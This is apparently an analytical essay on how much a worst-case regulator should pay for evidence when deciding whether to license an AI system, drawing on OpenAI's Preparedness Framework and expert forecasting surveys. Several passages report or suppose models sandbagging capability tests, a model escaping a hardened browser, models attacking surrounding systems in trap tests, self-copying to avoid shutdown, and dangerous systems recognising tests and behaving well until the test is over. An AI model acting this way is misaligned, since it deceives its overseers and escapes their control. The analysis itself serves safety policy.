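Let s be the probability of a favourable forecast if the system is safe, and d the probability of one if it is dangerous. If she approves only after a favourable forecast, her expected utility is

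10s(1 − p) − 100dp

This falls as p rises, so the worst case is always the upper bound, b. As long as b is above 1/11, the most she would pay for the forecast is

max{0, 10s(1 − b) − 100db}

which is positive only if s/d is greater than 10b/(1 − b). With b at 0.30, a favourable forecast must be more than 4.3 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. For a pass on her usual test the ratio is only 2, so the test is worth nothing to her. Perfect information is worth 7.

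The table shows how the prices change with the upper bound. The stricter test passes 60% of safe systems and 5% of dangerous ones.

| Highest credible probability | Perfect information | Ratio a favourable result must exceed | Usual test | Stricter test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4.3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
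| 0.9 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | None is enough | 0 | 0 |

In the last row she is in the position of Savage's man with the ladder, and no information has any value to her. In the other rows she pays what a Bayesian would pay if he were sure the upper bound was the right probability. If nine experts out of ten say 1% and she finds the tenth's higher estimate credible, the other nine make no difference to what she pays.

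Warnings are worth nothing to her because she is already withholding approval. If an alarm never sounds for a safe system, hearing it proves that the system is dangerous but doesn't change her decision. Its silence is useful only if the alarm misses fewer than 23% of dangerous systems. An alarm that misses 10% is worth 4 to her, and one that misses 30% is worth nothing.

Forecasts that are too weak to be useful alone can be useful together. One or two independent runs of her usual test are worth nothing, but three are worth 0.70, because a safe system is eight times as likely as an unsafe one to pass all three. Three forecasters who have all read the same papers may be no more useful than one, because their forecasts aren't independent.

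### When a company cannot rule danger out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a rule of roughly this form. It sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

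The framework describes models that *reach* a threshold, but OpenAI also applies it to models that might have reached one. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use outside data and applications, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system's safety report, calls this a precaution, because OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same reason for classifying a model released the next month. Higher scores do not seem to explain the agent's High classification. According to *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the agent did about as well as an earlier model, o3, on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

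The reasoning is clearest for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three skills that past very severe cyberattacks all required: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. OpenAI has a benchmark for each skill and regards high scores on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability. Its predecessor fell short on consistency, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* describes it as very capable in cybersecurity but below High.

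If high scores on all three benchmarks are necessary for High capability, one low score rules it out, just as a pass on the regulator's test does. Suppose 60% of the models without the capability score low on at least one benchmark, and no model with it does. At an upper bound of 30%, the benchmarks are worth 4.2 to the regulator. If 10% of capable models also score low, the value falls to 1.2, and at 14% it falls to zero.

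A capable model may score low on tests. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later get more out of it with better tools. It also considers the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms. A regulator who plans for the worst case may therefore gain more from research that makes low scores more trustworthy than from another forecast of how much harm AI will do.

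Once a model has scored high on all three benchmarks, running them again is pointless for this purpose. A harder test could still help. OpenAI's simulated networks, for instance, have no defenders who might notice an attack, so a model that does well there might fail against a defended target. While the precaution holds, evidence is useful for the decision only if it could rule out the danger.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

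On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model it later called GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

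OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that in further tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, and that OpenAI designated it Critical. Since the precautions were already in place, confirming Astra's capabilities had little value for deciding whether to take them. The tests could still have been worth running, because the precautions might have been lifted if Astra had performed poorly. The tests also uncovered two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the software's maintainers.

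The decision to release Astra depended on evidence about safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

Suppose the regulator can approve the system with safeguards. These sometimes block legitimate work, so they lower the payoff from a safe system from 10 to 9. If the system is dangerous, they reduce the loss from 100 to 10 when they work and do nothing when they fail. If the upper bound on the probability of danger is 30%, she approves only if the expected loss from a dangerous system is below 21, which means the highest credible chance that the safeguards fail must be below about 12%. Evidence about the safeguards can therefore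 change her choice even when nothing more can be learned about the model.

The refusal rate does not give this figure, because attackers can try many times and OpenAI has other layers of defence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the sections on safeguards because they generally omit the level of assurance, which corresponds to the 12% in the example, and so commit OpenAI to little.

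OpenAI's rule is looser than maxmin expected utility in other ways. Its safety advisers use "holistic judgment" as well as test results, and safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Treating a model as High also usually means releasing it with more protection, which gives up much less than withholding it would.

### Arguments about precaution

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It draws on the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities. The paper holds that the principle justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence, because the worst outcomes of AI are catastrophic. It also cites European authorities on precaution, including a court that gave public health, safety and the environment precedence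 over economic interests.

The argument is strongest where the cost of caution is purely economic and fairly small. It is harder to apply if "nobody can assign a probability" means that every probability up to 1 is credible. As the table shows, no evidence short of certainty could then justify approval, and nobody would have a reason to pay even for certainty. A precautionary rule therefore needs to specify what would count as ruling out the danger.

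*Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and recommends that other developers do the same. This avoids waiting for proof that may come only once the harm has occurred.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects to precaution in a different debate, about whether AI systems can suffer. Advocates of precaution there want cheap protective measures for any AI with a significant probability of sentience. The paper replies that this principle gives no confident guidance if nobody can tell which side of the threshold a system is on. A "cannot rule out" rule treats every doubtful case as dangerous, but it still needs a threshold. Few dangers have a probability of exactly 0, so someone has to decide how small a probability counts as ruled out, and people can disagree about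 whether a system is below that level.

### A limit in place of a ban

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to what a developer might learn, rather than to the probability of danger. In its model, a developer expands a technology in irreversible steps. The developer and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, but only the developer can learn more as it expands. Given the same beliefs, the developer wants to expand at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm. The regulator chooses a tax schedule without knowing what, if anything, the developer will learn.

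The schedule with the best worst case is a fixed fee and a hard limit on development. The limit maximises the combined expected payoff of both parties at the starting probability, and the fee takes the developer's whole expected gain. If the developer learns nothing, no other schedule can do better for the regulator. If the developer learns something, the regulator does at least as well as when it learns nothing. This is because any bad news that makes the developer stop early would make the regulator want to stop too, and the developer cannot develop past the limit even after good news.

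The licensing decision can illustrate this if approval comes in degrees. Let x be the scale of release, from 0 to 1. The regulator gets 10x if the system is safe and -100x² if it is dangerous, and the developer has the same gain but bears half the loss. Koh and Sanguanmoo's formula then sets the limit at

x = (1 − p)/(15p)

which is 60% of full scale if p is 0.1 and about 16% if p is 0.3. Suppose both parties see the result of the regulator's usual test before she sets the fee and the limit. Starting from 30%, a pass raises the limit to 31% and a fail lowers it to 9%. The test is worth 0.47 to her, counting the fee as her gain, although it was worth nothing when she could only say yes or no.

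The test's zero value therefore comes partly from the all-or-nothing licence. But this example assumes that a release at a tenth of the scale does a hundredth of the harm. If harm is proportional to scale, the best limit at 30% is 0, and the test again has no value. Limiting scale also does little against a catastrophe that needs only one copy of a system.

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for a *hard* limit because the developer may become confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same evidence, would want to stop. This can happen if disasters are rare and sudden, since each step without one makes the developer slightly more confident. Under other schedules, such as a tax proportional to development, the regulator's worst-case losses can grow without bound. If the regulator learns too, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the limit move, but only in response to her own beliefs, so a forecast that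 persuades only the developer should not change it.

Their model takes the starting probability as given, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to begin from 1% or 30%. The model also gives her a reason to want her own expertise.

### If withholding is dangerous too

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that developers must release current models quickly so that people can make software more secure before stronger models arrive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some merit. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to hinder some defensive work.

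Suppose withholding a safe system leaves a one-in-five chance of a loss of 100, because defenders lack a tool that would have stopped an attack. Withholding then has an expected utility of -20 if the system is safe and still 0 if it is dangerous. Its worst case is now at the *lowest* credible probability of danger, 1%, where it is worth -19.8. Approval can be worth as little as -23. Testing first and approving after a pass is worth at least -10.4, so the test is worth 9.4, or 5.0 if the regulator can randomise. If she cannot randomise, the test has value when the chance of the loss from withholding a safe system is between about 7% and 65%. Below that range she withholds without testing, and above it she approves without testing. Evidence about either the lowest or the highest credible probability of danger is now useful to her.

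Other developers' choices have a similar effect. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it admits the change publicly, and its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. OpenAI attached these conditions to avoid a race to the bottom, which could easily follow if every developer used the others' releases to justify relaxing its own safeguards. If a rival's release meant that the regulator's approval would add a loss of only 40 to the harm already done, her usual test would be worth 0.6.

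Withholding a system may also prevent anyone from learning about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe work by the economist Joshua Gans (2024) in which people learn about a technology only if it is adopted. Suppose the regulator can allow a trial at 1% of full scale, with 1% of the gains and losses, and withholding a safe system again causes no loss. If the trial would expose 90% of dangerous systems and never raise a false alarm, it is worth 3.77 to her at an upper bound of 30%. If it would expose only 70%, she should refuse it, because a trial without incident would not justify approval.

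### If the upper bound can move

The 30% bound is itself a judgement, and research may show that it rests on a mistake. If a study discredited every estimate above 5%, approval would be worth at least 4.5 and the regulator would approve. But a strict worst-case regulator would not pay for the study, because in her worst case it confirms the 30% and she withholds approval as before. She would value the study only if she were confident that it had some minimum chance of lowering the bound. If she is sure that it has at least a 20% chance of lowering the bound to 5%, it is worth at least 0.9.

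OpenAI's thresholds can change too. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the original thresholds. A developer that changes a threshold as its models reach it may have good reasons, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does.

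A limit can instead come with preset conditions for lifting it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under such a rule, progress in monitoring has a clear value because it can lift the limit, which a reassuring forecast cannot do.

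That month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI in the meantime, so they do not regard stopping as the safe option.

### If the regulator minimises regret

A regulator who minimises her largest regret, measured state by state, also counts the 10 she loses by withholding a safe system. If she can randomise, perfect information is worth 9.09 to her and the usual test 0.76, the same as when any probability was credible. Her least favourable priors, 1/11 and 1/6, both lie between 1% and 30%, so raising the upper bound from 30% to 100% changes neither value. For the worst-case regulator, the same change reduces the value of perfect information from 7 to 0.

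The test is worth less to a regulator who minimises her largest expected regret if she cannot randomise, and a public authority may not be able to. Withholding then has a largest expected regret of 9.9, compared with 11.8 for approving after a pass, so she withholds and the test is worth nothing to her. The stricter test would reduce her largest expected regret to 4.3, so it is worth 5.6 to her, more than twice its value to the worst-case regulator. Both regulators value a test only if dangerous systems rarely pass it.

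## Disputed probabilities of an AI catastrophe

The amount the worst-case regulator would pay for a forecast depended on the highest probability of danger she found credible. In practice she would have to get that probability from experts, and some groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The amount she should pay to find out who is right depends on how she combines their estimates.

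### Recent estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

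| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits the last two rows, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. All groups thought smaller disasters far more likely. The median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

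If the regulator used the experts' figures for 2100 in the licensing decision, she would approve at 2% and withhold approval at 10%. If she gave the two scenarios equal weight, she would approve, and learning which one would occur would be worth 0.5 to her. This applies the figures beyond their scope, because they cover everything AI might do worldwide this century, and a single licence adds only part of that risk.

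Medians also hide how much people disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that across all the panel's questions, about half the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A set containing only each expert's best guess of a date or an amount would therefore leave out much of the uncertainty.

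The scenarios are also disputed. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, argues that the slow scenario in an earlier survey already described something close to artificial general intelligence. If so, progress slower than that scenario might carry less risk. The post also points out that the institute asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match in 2030, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But someone who answers 30% may be sure that the panel will split 30–70, or may think there is a 30% chance that everyone will pick that scenario.

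Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that framing affects answers to its surveys of AI researchers, which is why it asks similar questions in several ways. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents to one of these surveys put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from a doomer's perspective. If other sceptics also refused, the survey overstates researchers' concern.

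*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that, on the whole, they were not worried about an existential threat. A regulator could probably get a higher or lower average estimate of the probability of catastrophe by surveying different experts.

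### Eight weeks of argument

The institute has twice tried to bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and hoped the participants would reach a consensus, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* they did not. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

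For the second attempt, in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group had 11 specialists suggested by the effective altruism community and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants read, forecast and argued over eight weeks, and the median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives each group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

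| Group | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

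The two groups disagreed much less on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. A regulator who used either figure as her probability of danger would withhold approval, so learning which was right would have no value to her.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in aligning AI with human aims, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The institute estimated that one of the best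 cruxes would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

That seems very little, but it is about as much as the regulator's usual test achieves. Suppose sceptics put the probability that a system is dangerous at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 20%, and both agree that 60% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones pass the test. A pass lowers the estimates to 0.05% and 11%. A fail raises them to 0.17% and 30%, which widens the gap. On average, the sceptics expect the concerned experts' estimate to fall to 18.8%, and the concerned experts expect the sceptics' estimate to rise to 0.107%. Each side expects its own estimate to stay the same on average.

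The concerned experts would approve only after two passes in a row, and the sceptics would withhold approval only after nine fails. Even this assumes that both sides interpret the results in the same way. In the collaboration, the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

### Scoring a question by how far it moves a belief

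*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute looks for better cruxes. Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. Each person then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change this probability a lot, and gave the new probability if each event happened. The answers form a tree that leads from near-term events to the final outcome. The researchers turned the suggested events into 75 questions with definite answers.

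To score a question, they measure the expected change in a forecaster's belief. Let p be her probability of extinction now and q her probability once she knows the answer. The distance between the two is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is the average of D over the answers yes and no, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. An event that would change her mind completely therefore scores low if she thinks it almost impossible. The researchers then divide by the score of an oracle that reveals whether extinction will happen, because otherwise people who start near 0% or 100% could never give a high score.

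Eight superforecasters rated a shortlist of questions. The top question, with 6.3% of the oracle's score, was whether by 2050 AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and experts would then judge the world's response ineffective. The second, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. A popular question from forecasting websites, about a long-running bet on the Turing test, scored 0.3%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews on average scored nine times higher than popular ones from the websites. With so few raters, one person's strong opinion could lift a question to the top, and every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it.

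McCaslin and colleagues call the score "value of information", but it doesn't measure how much anyone should pay for the information. The table's score for the regulator's usual test uses the same method, with danger in place of extinction.

| Probability of danger | Share of the oracle's score | What the test is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 0 |

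At p = 0.05, the test would have come second on the superforecasters' list, yet the regulator would approve whatever the result. The score is higher still in the last row, where she would withhold approval whatever the result. A high score means that a question is relevant to the outcome, but the regulator also needs to know the threshold between approving and withholding to tell whether the answer could change her decision.

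The same goes for the real questions. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was about 0.25%, and on average they would multiply their estimates by 23 if the top-rated event happened. That would raise 0.25% to about 6%, still below the 9.1% at which the regulator stops approving. Extinction would be far worse than a loss of 100, though, so a real threshold should be lower.

### What it is worth to know which camp is right

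Suppose the regulator's panel splits into two camps, one at 0.1% and the other at 20%. She could treat them as two hypotheses with equal weight, which gives her a single probability of 10.05%. She then withholds approval and gets 0. If she learned which camp was right, she would approve at 0.1%, for an expected utility of 9.89, and withhold at 20%. That information is therefore worth ½ × 9.89, or 4.95.

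Suppose instead that she keeps every probability from 0.1% to 20% in her credal set, which is this wide because the camps disagree, and follows maxmin expected utility. Learning which camp is right is then worth 0 to her, because in her worst case the concerned camp is right and she withholds approval as before. Perfect information about the technology itself would still be worth 8 to her.

If she instead minimises her largest expected regret, she would pay 9.89 to learn which camp is right, or 5.42 if she can randomise between approving and withholding. A simpler approach is to count her admissible options, which fall from two to one once she learns which camp is right.

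Averaging has the advantage that Good's theorem applies, so she would never pay to avoid evidence. It also lets the sceptics' view affect her price, which the worst-case rule does not. The obvious objection is that the equal weights reflect how the institute recruited its panel, with 11 members in each group, which is no evidence that the groups are equally likely to be right. If the panel had 13 sceptics and nine concerned experts, and she weighted each person equally, her probability would drop to 8.2% and she would approve.

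Even with equal weights, she has to choose a method for combining the experts' judgements. Lohn (2026) describes several in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, and the table applies them to the two camps.

| Method | Combined probability of danger | Expected utility of approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the probabilities | 10.05% | -1.1 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.6% | 8.3 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.025% | 9.97 |
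| Yager's rule | 0.02% to 20.1% | -12.1 to 9.98 |
| Keep the credal set | 0.1% to 20% | -12 to 9.89 |

Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, here 1 to 999 and 1 to 4. Dempster's rule multiplies the two probabilities of danger, multiplies the two probabilities of safety, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is lower than either camp's estimate because the rule treats the estimates as independent evidence, and even a 20% chance of danger counts as evidence of safety. Yager's rule uses the same products but assigns the cases where the camps contradict each other to ignorance, and so gives almost the original range.

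Lohn recommends the last two rules only for experts with independent evidence, and logarithmic pooling for people who have judged the same evidence. Camps that have spent weeks reading the same material are closer to the second case. With logarithmic pooling, the regulator would approve, whereas with a simple average she would not. She would get a probability of 1.6% by giving the sceptics a weight of 93%, and with that weight, learning which camp is right is worth only 0.88.

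The weights affect her choice more than they affect the value of learning which camp is right. Suppose she doesn't know what weight the sceptics deserve but would accept any weight from 30% to 70%. She can't tell whether to approve, because approval requires a weight above about 55%. But learning which camp is right is worth between 2.97 and 5.42 across that range. So a regulator who can't decide how to average the camps' probabilities may still be able to decide whether to fund research, which seems a better response to the disagreement than valuing the information at 0.

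No available study will reveal with certainty which camp is right. If the camps are weighted equally, a study that points to the right one 80% of the time is worth 2.76, while one that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.57 and one that is right 55% of the time is worth only 0.02. Resolving a crux that closes a twentieth of the gap between the camps may also be worth very little by itself.

Whether the disagreement matters also depends on the stakes. With a gain of 10 from a safe system, both camps would approve if the loss from a dangerous one were below 40, and both would withhold approval if it were above 9,990. It matters which camp is right only if the loss is between those figures. Someone who thinks that extinction is a million times worse than any benefit of the technology would withhold approval at a probability of either 0.1% or 20%, and so doesn't need to settle which is correct.

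### Asking experts how much they don't know

Lohn suspects that some of the disagreement comes from the question itself, since a single probability mixes likelihood with ignorance. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die on which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and the upper number Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory.

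An expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), her certainty that it will not (N), and her ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates a probability as C/(C + N). He shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could hold the same Belief in catastrophe even though they initially estimated its probability at 0.1% and 25%, respectively.

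| | C | N | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody asked the participants for them. If they were right, the groups would disagree about how strong the case *against* catastrophe is, which would suggest looking for different evidence. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask, besides the usual question, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

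The answers would help to explain a dispute but might be a poor basis for a worst-case rule. A maxmin regulator who took Plausibility as her upper bound would pay 5 for perfect information if she believed the sceptics in the table, and 0.015 if she believed the concerned experts. She would pay less to reduce the experts' ignorance when they admitted more of it. Lohn also concedes that people have more practice at estimating probabilities, and that his methods for combining experts sometimes give strange results.

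### A test that the system may recognise

The two camps can also disagree about what a test result means. Suppose an AI system can sometimes tell when it is being tested, and a dangerous one then behaves well until the test is over. The regulator knows that p is 0.05 and that 60% of safe systems pass, but the share of dangerous systems that pass, d, could be anything from 0 to 100%.

After a pass, the probability of danger is 0.05d/(0.57 + 0.05d), which ranges from 0 to 8.1%. After a fail, it is 0.05(1 − d)/(0.38 + 0.05(1 − d)), which ranges from 0 to 11.6%. Either result dilates her probability from 5% to a range that includes 5%. A fail raises the probability of danger if dangerous systems usually reveal themselves, but a pass raises it if they usually recognise the test and so pass more often than safe systems do.

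Under maxmin expected utility, she approves after a pass, because even 8.1% is below the threshold, and withholds approval after a fail. Over the whole range of d, this policy is worth at least

10 × 0.57 − 100 × 0.05 = 0.7

Without the test she would have approved, with an expected utility of 4.5. If she chooses step by step, the test is therefore worth −3.8. In the worst case every dangerous system passes, so withholding approval after a fail only blocks safe systems. If she plans ahead, she resolves to approve whatever the result, and the test is worth 0. She might find that plan hard to defend in public after a system has failed.

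The next table shows how the value changes if she can narrow the range for d.

| Share of dangerous systems that pass | Choice after a fail, step by step | Value, step by step | Value, planning ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 100% | Withhold | -3.8 | 0 |
| 0 to 50% | Withhold | -1.3 | 0 |
| 0 to 10% | Withhold | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 30% to 100% | Approve | 0 | 0 |

The test helps her only if she is sure that fewer than 24% of dangerous systems pass. If she is sure that more than 24% pass, the test does no harm, because she knows it is too weak to justify changing her mind. It does harm when she doesn't know whether the share is above or below 24%. Research into whether systems recognise tests could therefore make it worth running a test that she would otherwise be right to avoid.

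If p is 0.1, she withholds approval without a test, and the test can't make her worse off. The test is worth 2.4 if 30% of dangerous systems pass, but the possibility of recognition makes it worthless if that share could be above 54%.

Existing evidence on deception may not narrow the range of d much. Lohn cites a finding that models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but adds that experts don't know when a model would behave deceptively in the first place. The 85% figure can't simply be used for d, because a dangerous system might behave differently in the regulator's test.

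Evidence that an AI had been deceptive outside a test would raise superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction more than experts'. McCaslin and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, developers or experts would conclude after a costly incident that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively. If this happened, the superforecasters would multiply their estimates by an average of 3.2, and the experts by only 1.1.

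### When the main effects lie elsewhere

More research on safety may not help if the most important consequences of a decision have little to do with safety. Philosophers call someone "clueless" if she thinks the distant effects of her choice could outweigh everything she can foresee, but has no good reason to expect them to be good or bad on balance. Imprecise probabilities are a natural way to represent cluelessness.

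Suppose that approving the technology would also change the distant future in ways whose expected value could be anything from −50 to +50, whether or not the technology is safe. Approval is then worth between −40.1 and 59.9 if the sceptical camp is right, and between −62 and 38 if the concerned camp is right. Under maximality, the regulator may approve or withhold in both cases, so learning which camp is right no longer rules out either option. Proof that the technology is dangerous would still rule out approval, but proof that it is safe would leave both options open. Under maxmin expected utility, the value of perfect information about safety falls from 8 to 0, because approving even a safe technology could be worth −40.

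A regulator who assumes that the good and bad distant effects cancel out would still pay 4.95 to learn which camp is right. A person who is clueless about these effects denies having grounds for that assumption, since not knowing the sign of an effect is different from knowing that its expected value is 0. A critic could reply that withholding approval also changes the distant future, so it is arbitrary to give that option a certain value of 0. If the unknown effects are the same whichever option the regulator chooses, they don't affect the comparison, and the original prices still apply.

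Research can itself have unknown effects. For example, publishing a test for dangerous capabilities might help other developers build those capabilities. The research would then not be free information in Good's sense, so his theorem would not show that the regulator should accept it, even if she had an exact probability for every other question.
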